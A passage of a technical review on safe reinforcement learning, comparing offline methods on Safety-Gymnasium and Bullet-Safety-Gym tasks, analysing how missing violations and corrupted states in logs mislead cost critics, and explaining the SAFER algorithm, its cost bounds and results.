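Published results for these methods are only partly comparable because the papers use different limits and baseline figures. Zheng et al. and Kushwaha et al. report identical results for their shared baselines on Car-Circle, Car-Run and Ball-Run, which suggests the settings match on these tasks. The table gives normalised reward and cost, with a cost of 1 equal to the limit of 5 violations per episode. Constrained Decision Transformer (CDT) predicts actions with a sequence model, BCQ-Lagrangian adds a cost penalty to an offline learner, and CPQ treats unfamiliar actions as unsafe.

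| Method | Car-Circle reward / cost | Car-Run reward / cost | Ball-Run reward / cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating the whole log | 0.65 / 11.16 | 0.96 / 1.88 | 0.67 / 11.38 |
| BCQ-Lagrangian | 0.68 / 8.84 | 0.84 / 2.51 | 0.43 / 6.25 |
| CPQ | 0.49 / 4.48 | 1.06 / 10.49 | 0.85 / 13.67 |
| CDT | 0.71 / 2.19 | 0.99 / 1.10 | 0.32 / 0.45 |
| FISOR | 0.40 / 0.11 | 0.73 / 0.14 | 0.18 / 0.00 |
| Safe-DQL | 0.72 / 0.00 | 0.73 / 0.20 | 0.25 / 0.00 |

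BCQ-Lagrangian, which adds a penalty to an offline learner, exceeded the limit on all three tasks, so adding a penalty was not enough. FISOR and Safe-DQL met the limit on all three. FISOR also met it on all 26 tasks in its paper with one set of training parameters, although its reward was often low.

Safe-DQL's result on Car-Circle stands out because the other methods with a reward above 0.6 far exceeded the limit. However, the result comes from a short conference paper with three random seeds and needs replication. Complex methods were not always necessary. On Car-Run, Kushwaha and colleagues report a reward of 0.96 and a cost of 0.01 for a policy that imitated only safe trajectories.

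### What a mostly safe log leaves out

Unlike the benchmark logs, a log of careful driving may contain almost no violations, which leaves the cost critic much less to learn from.

If every recorded cost is zero, a critic that returns zero for every state and action fits the log perfectly, because its target is 0 + γ · 0 = 0 whichever action the policy draws. This critic predicts the same cost for driving across the boundary as for steering away from it.

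A policy can still be safe without a useful cost critic if it stays near the data. Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) found in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* that offline learners often performed well even when the rewards were replaced with zeros, random numbers or the negatives of their true values. On several logs for a simulated hopping robot, the resulting policies kept the robot upright for longer than the policy that had collected the data, and sometimes did better than policies trained with the true rewards.

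Li and colleagues describe a "survival instinct" that comes from pessimism, the practice of giving low values to actions whose consequences the data do not show. A sufficiently pessimistic learner behaves as if it had an extra constraint to stay within the data along its whole future path. It therefore avoids an action found in the data if that action leads to a state outside the data ten steps later, whereas simple imitation does not look ahead.

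The safety result is that the learned policy visits only safe states with high probability. It requires mainly that the log cover only safe states and that some safe policy be able to stay within the data indefinitely, along with further technical assumptions about coverage. Li and colleagues suggest meeting the first condition by deleting unsafe states, which requires the recorded states and costs to be correct.

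In a test on Safety-Gymnasium logs, Li and colleagues removed every transition with a cost and ran two pessimistic algorithms, ATAC and PSPI, without any safety constraint. The results were comparable to the best specialised method for each task, and costs were generally low. The exceptions were the circle tasks. They call these results preliminary and suspect that the circle logs are difficult, since other methods also struggle with them.

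Staying close to the logged data also protects the learner less as the data becomes more varied. A diverse log offers many ways to stay within the data, some of them bad, so the learner needs a correct reward to choose between them. More variety can therefore harm a learner that relies on staying close to the log, even though it can help a critic that has good labels.

In *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline*, Xue, Yuan and colleagues (2026) removed the violations from the logs of 17 Safety-Gymnasium tasks and got much worse results. FISOR met the cost limit on none of the tasks, and its cost averaged 10.70 times the limit. LSPC met the limit on two. Even imitating the violation-free logs exceeded the limit on every task, with an average cost of 4.44 times the limit.

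They attribute the failures to states that are safe but infeasible. A car just inside the boundary and moving outwards at full speed has not yet violated the safety constraint, but no steering can keep it inside. If a human operator always stops the car at this point, or someone later deletes the crossing, the log contains the approach but no crossing, so a learner treats the approach as safe.

PROCO uses a learned simulator to create the violations missing from the safe log. A large language model first writes a cost function from a verbal description of the safety rule, with instructions to make it stricter than the rule. The algorithm checks that the function flags 100 known unsafe samples and does not flag too much of the safe log. It then trains several models to predict the next state and uses them to simulate short continuations from logged states, with some noise in the actions. It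 keeps the continuations that contain a violation and uses them to learn which states are infeasible.

The table compares FISOR's normalised costs with and without violations in the log. A value of 1 means ten violations per episode. The first column of results comes from Zheng and colleagues and the other two from Xue and colleagues, so differences in set-up may explain part of the change.

| Task | FISOR, log with violations | FISOR, violations removed | FISOR with PROCO, violations removed |
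|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Button 1 | 0.26 | 28.01 | 0.60 |
| Car-Button 2 | 0.58 | 25.96 | 0.99 |
| Car-Goal 1 | 0.83 | 4.10 | 0.02 |
| Car-Goal 2 | 0.33 | 14.56 | 0.52 |
| Car-Push 1 | 0.28 | 1.91 | 0.93 |
| Car-Push 2 | 0.89 | 8.04 | 0.04 |

Across all 17 tasks, PROCO reduced FISOR's average cost to 0.60 and brought 15 tasks within the limit. Much of this added safety came with a large loss of performance, as the average reward fell from 0.50 to 0.14. PROCO also depends on its simulator. Longer simulations reduced safety on navigation tasks, where the next state is harder to predict, and the stricter cost function helps because it makes simulated violations occur within fewer steps. The method also needs a clear description of the rule, and its main tests used some unsafe data in the 100 samples that checked the cost function.

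These findings do not directly contradict the survival instinct, because Xue and colleagues did not test ATAC or PSPI, which penalise leaving the data over the long term. FISOR and LSPC rely on weighted imitation, and in a small grid world Li and colleagues had already shown that imitation fails when bad trajectories stop early. But pessimism about cost alone did not solve the problem. CCAC, which deliberately raises its cost estimates, met the limit on only three of the 17 tasks.

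Xue and colleagues also added the violations back to the log in stages. PROCO was consistently safer than FISOR while unsafe data was scarce. When the log contained all the violations, PROCO still reduced cost but also reduced reward, so it is mainly useful for logs with too few violations to locate the safety boundary.

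## What wrong states do inside the training data

An accurate log can mislead a cost critic only through what it leaves out. A log with wrong states also adds false evidence, because it pairs real actions and costs with places where the car never was. The harm depends on how the error got into the log, and it is greatest when the error affects the few dangerous records that a safety constraint relies on.

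### One wrong position affects two transitions

Suppose the car in Car-Circle is 0.02 inside the boundary and heading outwards. It holds its course, crosses the boundary and incurs a cost. An accurate log stores this step as (s, a, r, c, s′), with s just inside the boundary, c equal to 1 and s′ just outside. A faulty log records the car as 0.50 inside at the start of the step and everything else correctly.

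The critic's update changes the estimate Q_c(s, a), so if s is wrong, it changes the wrong estimate. If a distance of 0.02 from the boundary is recorded as 0.50, the critic assigns a high cost to holding course at 0.50, which is harmless. Its estimate for holding course at 0.02, which is dangerous, does not change.

A wrong s can also mislead the policy directly. A method that imitates the logged actions learns to hold course at 0.50, even if no car ever did so there. CVPO avoids this by sampling its own candidate actions in each stored state and rating them with its critics, but those critics learned from the same faulty data.

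The wrong position is also the s′ of the previous step. In that step the car approached the boundary without crossing it, so c is 0 and the critic's target is γQ_c(s′, a′). If the log records s′ as 0.50 inside the boundary, the policy chooses an action suited to that position and the critic rates it as safe, so the target makes the approach look safe too. The error then spreads to earlier steps, as extrapolation errors do. Offline methods such as FISOR leave the unrecorded action a′ out of the target, but they still evaluate the recorded s′, so this error still affects them.

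How often both transitions are affected depends on how the data is stored. *Tackling Data Corruption in Offline Reinforcement Learning via Sequence Modeling* (2024) treats a log as whole trajectories, so each state appears only once and is shared by both transitions. If 30 per cent of the states in such a log are wrong, at random, then 51 per cent of the transitions (1 − 0.7²) contain at least one wrong state. *Towards Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning under Diverse Data Corruption* (Yang, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) instead stores each transition separately and corrupts s and s′ independently. A faulty sensor would not behave like this, but the two effects can then be measured separately.

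### Sensor errors and storage errors

The behaviour policy acts on the sensor's reading before the log records it, so an error in the reading affects the action too. The car was 0.02 inside the boundary, but the sensor reported 0.50, so the policy held its course, which is sensible at 0.50. The recorded action therefore fits the recorded state, but the cost and next position depend on the true state.

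A storage error happens after the car has acted. *Robust Policy Expansion for Offline-to-Online RL under Diverse Data Corruption* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) models this case for agents that start from a log and then continue to learn by interacting. The interaction stays clean, and the error enters when the buffer stores the data. In Car-Circle, the most dangerous storage error puts the car at 0.02 in the log while it actually holds its course at 0.50, so the log appears to show a car driving straight on at the very edge without any cost.

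A learner that copies the log recovers the behaviour policy, as a rule from readings to actions, when the errors come from the sensors, because the driver acted on the same wrong readings that were logged. If the readings were corrupted in storage, the driver acted on different readings from those in the log, so the learner picks up a rule that no driver followed.

For the cost critic, the effect of a sensor error depends on which sensor the new policy uses and where it drives. If the same faulty sensor stays on the car, holding course at a reading of 0.50 carries some risk, and the log includes that risk. If engineers repair the sensor first, the critic will overestimate the cost at 0.50. Even with the faulty sensor, the estimate is only right for a policy that drives in similar places to the logged one, because a car that spends more time at the edge will more often be at 0.02 when its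 sensor reports 0.50.

Sensor errors are also harder to trace. In the theoretical model of *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (2023), an adversary alters the reward and the next state before the data collector sees them. The collector's later actions depend on the altered state, so it is hard to tell whether a change comes from corruption at the current step or an earlier one.

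### Where the cost label came from

In the experiments by Liu and colleagues, the simulator computes the cost from the car's true position, so a false observation never changes the label. A physical car may have something similar, such as a contact sensor that registers collisions regardless of the position sensor's reading. But if software later computes the cost from the recorded positions, any error in those positions also affects the label.

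Suppose a sensor records the car as 0.05 further inside the boundary than it is, and the car spends a whole 300-step episode 0.03 outside. The logged position is then 0.02 inside throughout. Costs computed from the log total 0 for the episode, while the true total is 300 against a limit of 5. The logged positions and cost labels agree, so checking one against the other would not reveal the error, and more data from the same sensor would repeat it.

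With an independent cost signal, the same log would contain 300 violations by a car that appears to be inside the zone, and someone could at least notice the contradiction. A critic trained on these records would learn to predict high costs for readings just inside the boundary, which is correct for a car that keeps this sensor.

### How safe records dilute dangerous ones

Even with correct cost labels, wrong states can make a dangerous action look much safer. In a hypothetical example, a car accelerates either near the edge or far from it. Accelerating has a cost of 1 with probability 0.8 near the edge and always has a cost of 0 far from it.

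Suppose a log contains 100 records from near the edge, with an average cost of 0.8, and 100 from far away, with a cost of zero. A fault swaps the state label in 20 per cent of each group. The records labelled "near" now consist of 80 that were near the edge and 20 that were not, so their average cost is 0.8 × 80 / 100 = 0.64. The records labelled "far" have an average cost of 0.8 × 20 / 100 = 0.16.

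A mostly safe log contains many more records from safe places. With 1,000 far records and 100 near ones, a swap rate of 5 per cent does more damage than 20 per cent did before. The "near" group keeps 95 of its own records and gains 50 from the far state, so its average cost is 76/145, or about 0.52. The "far" group gains five records from the near state, and its average cost is 4/955, or about 0.004.

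In general, if accelerating near the edge has a true cost of p, the swap rate is q and there are m far records for each near one, the estimated cost near the edge is

p(1 − q) / (1 − q + qm)

With a swap rate of 5 per cent, the estimate falls to half the true cost when there are 19 far records for each near one (m = 19). With 100 far records for each near one, the estimate is about 0.13. The many safe records swapped into the dangerous state dilute the few dangerous ones, while the dangerous records swapped the other way hardly change the estimate for the safe state. Collecting ten times as much data in the same proportions would not correct the estimate. A log of careful driving contains few violations, so even a small error rate can make the estimated cost of a dangerous state much too low.

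The same effect applies to a neural network, even though it does not sort states into two groups. Training with a squared error moves the network's estimate towards the average target among records that look alike, and wrong states change which records look alike. The size of the error limits the effect. A position error of 0.05 can only mix records whose true positions are close together, whereas a sensor dropout or a mismatched timestamp can make a car in the middle of the zone appear to be at its edge.

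Wrong next states distort the estimates in another way. Suppose a car far from the edge can coast there for ever without cost, while a car near the edge accelerates and the episode then ends. The critic already values the near state at the diluted figure of 0.524. If 5 per cent of the coasting records wrongly give the near state as s′, the estimated cost V of coasting settles at

V = 0.995 × (0.95V + 0.05 × 0.524)

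which gives V ≈ 0.48, although the true cost is 0. Each update adds only a little false risk, but the car coasts for so many steps that it builds up. The true costs of the two states differ by 0.8, and the estimates differ by about 0.05. A policy that relies on these estimates has almost no reason to avoid the edge.

### Experiments with corrupted logs

The closest measurements come from tasks that have a reward but no cost. Yang and colleagues used logs for three simulated robots, HalfCheetah, Walker2d and Hopper, recorded while an agent was still learning. In 30 per cent of the transitions, they added random noise of up to one standard deviation to each number in s or in s′, but kept the rewards correct. They then tested the trained policies with accurate observations and scored them on a scale where a random policy gets 0 and an expert gets 100.

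The table gives the average over the three robots. Imitation copies the logged actions. CQL gives low values to unfamiliar actions, and EDAC and MSG give low values to actions whose estimates differ across a group of critics. IQL estimates values from logged actions only, then imitates the better of those actions. SQL is related to IQL.

| Method | Noise in s | Noise in s′ |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 21.5 | 23.8 |
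| CQL | 23.7 | 9.9 |
| EDAC | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| MSG | 2.1 | 7.2 |
| SQL | 3.3 | 25.0 |
| IQL | 33.5 | 18.6 |

Imitation serves as a check because it never uses s′, so noise there cannot affect it. Its score fell only slightly with noise in s. Results varied widely among the methods that learn values, and neither noise in s nor noise in s′ was always worse. SQL nearly failed with noise in s, while CQL and IQL scored lower on average with noise in s′. For IQL, this is mainly due to Hopper, where it scored 52.0 with noise in s and 1.3 with noise in s′. On HalfCheetah, noise in s was worse for IQL.

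Some methods were particularly vulnerable to wrong states. EDAC scored 100.8 on Hopper with noise in the actions, but only 1.0 with noise in the state s. According to Yang and colleagues, EDAC and MSG were highly sensitive even when 10 per cent of the transitions had wrong states.

Wrong next states s′ cause difficulty partly because they produce extreme targets. Yang and colleagues found that they give the target r + γV(s′) a heavy-tailed distribution, in which values far from the average are much more common than in a normal distribution. Wrong rewards did not have this effect. With a squared error, a target ten times as far from the estimate adds a hundred times as much to the loss, so a few bad records can dominate an update.

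IQL normally trains two critics and uses the lower estimate, a common safeguard against overrating actions. With wrong next states, this repeatedly lowered the values until they diverged towards large negative numbers, and a version with a single critic did better. The equivalent safeguard for costs, used in Safe-DQL, takes the higher of two estimates. It could make estimated costs keep rising in the same way, but these experiments do not test costs.

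Corruption also affects the policy. He and colleagues trained IQL on a Hopper log and found that its action probabilities had much heavier tails when the data was corrupted. The effect was stronger in the policy than in the targets. This matters little when the agent always takes its most probable action, as it did in the offline tests, but an agent that samples its actions will sometimes take an unlikely, poor one. If a constrained agent is close to its limit, such an action could violate the constraint even when the most probable action is safe. He and colleagues studied only rewards, however.

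Deliberately chosen errors in s were no worse than random ones. Yang and colleagues also shifted s, within the same range, to the point where a critic trained on clean data gave the logged action the lowest value. Each of the six methods in the table had a higher average score than with random noise, and CQL scored 48.3 instead of 23.7. At deployment, however, chosen errors are far more harmful than random ones. The difference is probably because an attacker at deployment targets the policy in use, while the attacker here altered each training record separately, before the new policy existed. Chosen errors in s′ or in the actions did more damage than random ones for most of the methods.

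Corrupted states remain a problem for newer methods. *Enhancing Robustness of Offline Reinforcement Learning Under Data Corruption via Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (Xu and Chen, 2025) reports that even robust algorithms fail when observations, or several parts of the data at once, are corrupted. Yang and colleagues also found that their own robust method struggled most with corrupted states. They attribute this to the extra mismatch between the states in the log and those the policy encounters later.

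### Adversarial training on replayed data

Liu and colleagues (2023) deliberately put false states into training data to test whether adversarial training, which works well with fresh data, would also work with a replay buffer. They tried two versions, both based on CVPO and the MC attacker.

ADV-CVPO attacks the agent while it gathers data. The policy chooses its action from the corrupted state ν(s), and the buffer stores (ν(s), a, r, c, s′), where the cost c and next state s′ are the true ones. This resembles a sensor error, because the policy chose the action from the stored state.

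In ADV-EM-CVPO, the policy acts on the true state s, and the buffer stores the correct transition. When the algorithm samples a batch for training, the attacker replaces s with ν(s). This resembles a storage error, because the action, cost and next state still correspond to s.

The table compares both with ordinary CVPO when nobody attacks the finished policy. Each entry gives reward and cost, and the cost limit is 5.

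| Task | CVPO | ADV-CVPO | ADV-EM-CVPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball-Circle | 622 / 0.0 | 4 / 0.0 | 296 / 17.4 |
| Car-Circle | 297 / 0.4 | 0.4 / 0.0 | 19 / 17.3 |
| Drone-Run | 347 / 0.0 | 223 / 38.0 | 260 / 22.2 |
| Ant-Run | 687 / 0.9 | 334 / 79.1 | 503 / 13.4 |

ADV-CVPO earned almost no reward on the two Circle tasks, so its zero cost there is little evidence of safety. On the two Run tasks, it turned a policy that was safe without an attack into one whose cost was many times the limit. It also did not reliably protect the policy from attacks. Under the MC attack on Drone-Run, its cost was 63.4, compared with 63.5 for ordinary CVPO. The Ant-Run cost of 79 had a standard deviation of 60.

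ADV-EM-CVPO exceeded the cost limit on all four tasks even without an attack. Its average costs across the no-attack, MC-attack and MR-attack tests were 26.4 on Ball-Circle, 14.0 on Car-Circle, 40.6 on Drone-Run and 16.2 on Ant-Run.

Liu and colleagues explain these failures with an argument that applies to training on false states in general. An attacker can show the same false observation for two different true states, so policies that respond differently to true observations may behave identically under attack. Training only on the false observations cannot determine which of these policies the agent learns, so it may fail to converge and can harm the agent's behaviour when there is no attack.

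The design of the two methods suggests further causes, though the experiments do not test them. In ADV-CVPO, s is a false state but s′ is a true one. The critic therefore evaluates s′ using the action that the policy would take with a correct observation, as if the attack had stopped after one step, but the agent faced an attack at every step. The buffer also keeps false states that an earlier attacker chose to mislead an earlier policy, and these may no longer be the ones that matter.

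ADV-EM-CVPO has a different weakness. The attacker uses the cost critic to choose a false state, and the critic then trains on the altered record. If the critic is wrong about what would happen to the agent when the policy acts on that false state, the data cannot correct the error, because the agent never acted on it.

ADV-PPOL, the on-policy method from 2022, avoids these mismatches because it learns only from fresh data collected under the current attack. The version in the 2023 paper replaces both s and s′ in each stored transition with the false observations the policy received. The critic therefore estimates the cost of the current policy under the current attack, which must stay below κ. In the 2023 comparison, ADV-PPOL had zero cost on all four tasks when there was no attack, and its highest average cost under the MC or MR attack was 2.1.

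## Training for robustness on unattacked data: the SAFER algorithm

Adversarial training probably failed on replayed data partly because the critics learned from records that contained false states. Liu and colleagues designed SAFER, their 2023 method, to keep false states out of those records. It perturbs observations only in the last stage of each update, when the policy network learns to reproduce actions that an earlier stage chose from accurate data.

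### One training iteration

SAFER repeats four steps:

1. The current policy drives with accurate observations, and the algorithm adds the new transitions to the replay buffer.
2. The algorithm samples a batch of transitions from the buffer and moves the reward and cost critics towards their usual targets.
3. For each state in the batch, it draws 32 candidate actions from the current policy (64 for the ant) and uses the critics to calculate how probable each one should be. This is the E-step.
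4. It trains the policy network to give the actions those probabilities, both when the network receives the true state and when it receives a harmful perturbation of it. This is the robust M-step.

E and M stand for expectation and maximisation, after a statistical method that alternates between these two steps. Steps 1 to 3 are the same as in CVPO, the off-policy algorithm from 2022, so the change that makes SAFER robust is entirely in step 4.

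### The E-step: choosing better actions

In a method such as PPOL, training adjusts the policy and the penalty weight λ in turn. For a fixed policy, the best λ is infinite if the cost is above the limit and zero if it is below, so the result depends heavily on how fast λ moves. Liu and colleagues developed the E-step for CVPO to avoid this problem. They suppose that the agent has succeeded at its task and ask which safe actions it most probably took. If the probability of success grows exponentially with the discounted reward, then for any trial distribution q over actions, the log-probability that policy π succeeds is at least

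J(q, π) = E_q[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …] − α · KL(q ‖ π)

up to scaling and a constant. Here α sets how much a difference between q and π counts against the reward. The E-step improves J by changing q, and the M-step then improves it by changing π.

A suitable α is hard to find because rewards differ in scale from task to task. CVPO therefore replaces the α term with a fixed limit δ on the KL divergence. Averaged over the states in the batch, the E-step solves this problem:

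- maximise the expected Q_r under q
- keep the expected Q_c under q at or below κ
- keep KL(q ‖ π) at or below δ.

The critics are fixed during this step, so the objective and the cost constraint are linear in q and the KL limit is convex. Setting the derivative of the Lagrangian to zero gives the solution directly:

q*(a | s) = π(a | s) · exp((Q_r(s, a) − λQ_c(s, a)) / η) / Z(s)

Z(s) makes the probabilities add up to 1. The solution increases the old policy's probability of choosing actions with high reward and low cost. λ sets how heavily cost is penalized, and η sets how strongly the probabilities respond to differences between actions.

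Suppose the old policy gives equal probability to three actions near the boundary in Car-Circle, and η is 2.

| Action | Q_r | Q_c | Old policy | q* with λ = 0 | q* with λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the circle | 10 | 6 | 0.33 | 0.69 | 0.19 |
| Turn in slightly | 8 | 2 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.51 |
| Turn in sharply | 5 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.06 | 0.31 |
| Expected cost | | | 2.67 | 4.65 | 2.13 |
| Expected reward | | | 7.67 | 9.21 | 7.45 |

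With λ = 0, the E-step ignores cost and favours following the circle. With λ = 1, the slight turn becomes the most probable action. If κ is 2.59, λ = 0 breaks the constraint and λ = 1 gives up more reward than necessary. A λ of about 0.8 brings the expected cost to 2.59 and the expected reward to 7.81.

A higher η keeps q* closer to the old policy. With λ = 1 and η = 10, the probabilities are 0.30, 0.37 and 0.33, almost the same as before. With η = 0.5, the slight turn has a probability of 0.87. A tight KL limit therefore requires a high η.

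The algorithm finds both numbers by minimising a function of just two variables:

g(η, λ) = λκ + ηδ + η · E_s[log E_{a∼π}[exp((Q_r − λQ_c) / η)]]

The slope of g with respect to λ is κ minus the expected cost under q*. If that cost is above κ, minimising g raises λ until the cost comes down. The function g is convex and usually has a single minimum. Exceptions include tasks in which every action in a state has the same future cost, so the choice of q cannot affect safety. Because λ is computed from scratch for each batch, it does not lag behind the policy as it can in PPOL.

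The calculation needs at least one distribution within δ of the current policy that meets the cost limit. If none exists, λ grows without bound. CVPO guards against this by limiting each M-step to a KL divergence smaller than δ, which keeps the old policy within reach of the next E-step. If the old policy was safe, the E-step can return to it or to something better, even after a bad update. This guarantee assumes that the critics are accurate.

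Otherwise, the E-step is only as accurate as the cost critic. Suppose the critic estimates the cost of following the circle as 1 when it is actually 6. With λ = 1 and η = 2, q* gives that action a probability of 74 per cent. The estimated expected cost is then 1.06, well within the limit, but the true expected cost is 4.75.

CVPO itself worked well on unperturbed observations. Liu and colleagues tested it with ten seeds on five tasks where robots had to follow a circle, reach goals or press buttons. It kept its cost closer to the limit than three off-policy algorithms with a cost penalty did, and after convergence the upper quartile of its cost was below the limit. CVPO is still a standard baseline. *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (2025), for example, includes it among its off-policy baselines.

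### The M-step: teaching the policy network

The E-step produces probabilities only for the sampled states and candidate actions. The car needs a policy for every state, so the M-step trains the policy network to imitate q*. In its ordinary form, it solves

maximise E_s E_{a∼q*(·|s)}[log π_new(a | s)], with KL(π_old(· | s) ‖ π_new(· | s)) ≤ ξ on average

This is supervised learning, like training a network to label images. The state is the input, and the actions weighted by q* are the labels. In the example with λ = 1, the network learns from the three actions with weights of 0.19, 0.51 and 0.31. The KL limit ξ keeps the network from fitting one batch too closely. When Liu and colleagues removed this limit from CVPO, the agent broke the cost constraint on one task and earned little reward on two others.

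Researchers already knew how to make supervised learning robust: change the input in the most harmful way within ε and keep the correct label. SAFER does the same with states. For each sampled state s, the MC attacker supplies a false observation ν(s), and the network trains on it with the action probabilities calculated for the true state:

maximise E_s E_{a∼q*(·|s)}[log π_new(a | ν(s))], with KL(π_old(· | s) ‖ π_new(· | ν(s))) ≤ ξ̃ on average

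Suppose the car is 0.02 inside the boundary, where q* favours a sharp turn, and the attacker changes the observation to 0.07. The network learns to turn sharply when it observes 0.07. The KL limit also keeps the new policy's response to the false observation close to the old policy's response to the true state.

A car that really is at 0.07 also observes 0.07, and the best action there may be to follow the circle. The network receives the same input for both cars, so it must compromise, and turning earlier than necessary reduces reward. Because the training objective averages over the batch, the compromise may not be the most cautious one. If most of the records that lead to an observation of 0.07 come from safe positions, those records influence the fit most.

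SAFER optimises the ordinary and robust objectives together, with a separate penalty weight for each KL limit. Each weight rises while the divergence exceeds its limit and falls when the divergence is small enough. In the detailed version of the algorithm, the attacker perturbs each state once per batch, and the network then takes between 6 and 15 training steps. The perturbations may therefore be slightly out of date by the last step.

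The perturbation range ε_t grows during training. If adversarial training starts at epoch T_s and takes T_i epochs to reach full strength, then at epoch t

ε_t = min{ε, ε · max(0, t − T_s) / T_i}

With T_s = 100, T_i = 200 and ε = 0.05, for example, the range is 0 until epoch 100, 0.025 at epoch 200 and 0.05 from epoch 300. Liu and colleagues use this schedule to make training more stable. The schedule also makes sense because the attacker relies on the cost critic, which predicts danger poorly at the start.

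### Why the critics' data stays clean

SAFER uses the false observation ν(s) only as an input to the policy network in the M-step. It does not store ν(s) in the buffer or train the critics on it. Each transition in the buffer still pairs a true state with the action, cost and next state that followed, so SAFER avoids the errors that spread through the critics in ADV-CVPO and ADV-EM-CVPO.

Some earlier defences did put false states into the buffer. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) describes a 2017 defence by Behzadan and Munir that periodically added perturbed states to the buffer of a learner without a cost constraint. They chose the perturbations to maximise the gap between the critic's estimate and its training target.

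Attackers that are trained agents are also difficult to use with off-policy learning. According to *Robust off-policy Reinforcement Learning via Soft Constrained Adversary* (2024), such an attacker learns from trajectories generated by a fixed policy, but an off-policy learner constantly updates its policy. SAFER avoids this problem because its attacker needs no training. The attacker follows the gradient of the current cost critic for up to 200 steps, so it changes whenever the critic and the policy do.

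The drawback of training on clean data is that the cost critic estimates the policy's cost when it acts on uncorrupted observations, so the constraint in the E-step applies to the unattacked policy. SAFER does not directly require the cost under attack to stay below κ, whereas ADV-PPOL does, because its critic learns from attacked episodes. SAFER instead relies on the M-step to make the policy behave almost the same with and without the attack, so that a policy that is safe without an attack remains safe under one.

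The attacker used in training is also somewhat short-sighted, because its critic evaluates each error as if every later observation will be correct. The attacker therefore looks for the most harmful single error rather than the most harmful sequence of errors.

### Why the ordinary M-step has to stay

A policy trained only on the robust objective may act well on false observations but not on true ones, because different policies can behave identically under attack. Liu and colleagues blame the same problem for the failures on replayed data.

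Suppose the attacker shows 0.07 whenever the car is 0.02 or 0.04 inside the boundary, and never shows 0.02. Two policies that differ only in their response to an observation of 0.02 then behave identically under this attack, even if one would turn inward at 0.02 and the other would drive straight out. The difference matters when there is no attack, because a working sensor will report 0.02 whenever the car is there.

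The published proof assumes that two true states share a false observation and builds two policies that differ only in those states. It also requires that the attacker never show those states, a condition the proposition omits. If the number of states is finite, at least one state is never shown, because two true states share an observation and too few remain to produce all the others.

The MC and MR attackers adapt to the policy. A further theorem shows that two policies can still behave the same way under attack when each faces its own worst attacker, provided that one policy's attacker would gain nothing from a larger perturbation range.

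The ordinary M-step removes the ambiguity by also training the network on true observations. When Liu and colleagues left out this step, the reward without attacks fell from 259 to 9 on Car-Circle and from 193 to 0 on Drone-Run.

### What the cost bounds prove

Liu and colleagues derive an upper limit on the cost under attack after one ordinary M-step and another after one robust M-step. Both assume that the policy before the update was safe when unattacked. For the ordinary step,

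V_c ≤ κ + 2C_m · [(d_V + Lε) / (1 − γ) + (√(2ξ) · γd_V + 4γL²ε²) / (1 − γ)²] · (p + γ / (1 − γ))

For the robust step,

V_c ≤ κ + 2C_m · [d_R / (1 − γ) + √(2ξ̃) · γd_R / (1 − γ)²] · (p + γ / (1 − γ))

C_m, L, ε and γ have the same meaning as in the earlier bound for a single wrong observation, and p is the largest value of p_s over all states. The new terms measure how much the update changes the policy, on a scale from 0 to 1:

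- d_V is the largest total variation distance, in any state, between the old and new policies when both see the true state.
- d_R is the largest such distance when the old policy sees the true state and the new one sees the attacker's observation.

The paper argues that the robust bound is generally tighter. The ordinary bound contains L, which measures how sharply the policy responds to changes in its input, and nothing in ordinary training limits L. The robust bound does not contain L, and the KL limit ξ̃ restricts how much an attack can change the policy's actions.

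The formulas alone do not support this claim, because the robust bound still includes the effect of the attack, as part of d_R. With γ = 0.99, C_m = 1, p = 0.1, L = 1, ε = 0.05 and the KL limits used for Car-Circle (ξ = 0.01 and ξ̃ = 0.012), the ordinary bound allows a cost of about 50,300 above κ if d_V is 0.1. The robust bound allows about 32,400 if d_R is also 0.1. If robust training achieves nothing and d_R equals d_V + Lε, or 0.15, the robust bound allows about 48,600. The robust bound is looser than the ordinary one when d_R is above about 0.16.

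The robust bound is therefore better only if training keeps d_R small. Training limits the average KL divergence over the states in a batch, but d_R is the maximum over all states, so training does not control it directly. An average of 0.012 would allow a divergence of 12 in one state out of a thousand if the others had none. Two bell curves of equal width have a divergence of 12 when their centres are almost five standard deviations apart, so the policy's actions in that one state could be almost completely different under attack. In Car-Circle, such a change would do the most harm in the rare states near the boundary.

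Like the 2022 bounds, neither bound usefully limits the size of the cost. The robust bound would fall below the maximum possible cost of 100 only if d_R were less than about 0.0003. The assumption that the previous policy was safe is also hard to check during training, because SAFER estimates the cost with a learned critic.

### Results on four tasks

Liu and colleagues tested SAFER on two Circle tasks and two Run tasks from Bullet-Safety-Gym, with a cost limit of 5. They trained each method with five seeds and tested it for 50 episodes in each of three conditions: without an attack, under the MC attacker and under the MR attacker. The table gives the average reward and cost over the three conditions.

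| Task | CVPO | ADV-PPOL | SAFER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball-Circle | 629 / 21.9 | 527 / 1.2 | 632 / 0.8 |
| Car-Circle | 276 / 32.1 | 307 / 0.3 | 302 / 0.1 |
| Drone-Run | 363 / 44.9 | 276 / 0.7 | 208 / 0.4 |
| Ant-Run | 695 / 83.8 | 650 / 0.6 | 522 / 0.8 |

CVPO's average cost was between 22 and 84, and SAFER reduced it to between 0.14 and 0.83. SAFER's highest average cost under either attacker was 1.99, on Ball-Circle under MR. ADV-PPOL was about equally safe, but it had to be trained under attack. CVPO trained with random noise was less safe, with average costs ranging from 3.3 on Car-Circle to 91.7 on Ant-Run.

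The authors describe SAFER's performance as comparable to ADV-PPOL's, which is true of safety but not of reward on every task. SAFER earned 20 per cent more reward than ADV-PPOL on Ball-Circle, about the same on Car-Circle, 25 per cent less on Drone-Run and 20 per cent less on Ant-Run.

Robustness also reduced reward when there was no attack. SAFER earned 2 per cent less than ordinary CVPO on Ball-Circle, 13 per cent less on Car-Circle, 28 per cent less on Ant-Run and 44 per cent less on Drone-Run. An operator who expects only mild sensor noise might find the last two reductions hard to accept.

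SAFER's reward rose under attack on all four tasks. On Car-Circle, it was 259 without an attack, 314 under MC and 333 under MR. This is probably because the trained car keeps some distance from the boundary, and an attack pushes it closer, where it earns more reward, usually without pushing it across.

The cost limit applies to an average, and some individual episodes exceeded it. On Ball-Circle under MR, the mean cost was 1.99 with a standard deviation of 3.51, which would be impossible if every episode had five violations or fewer.

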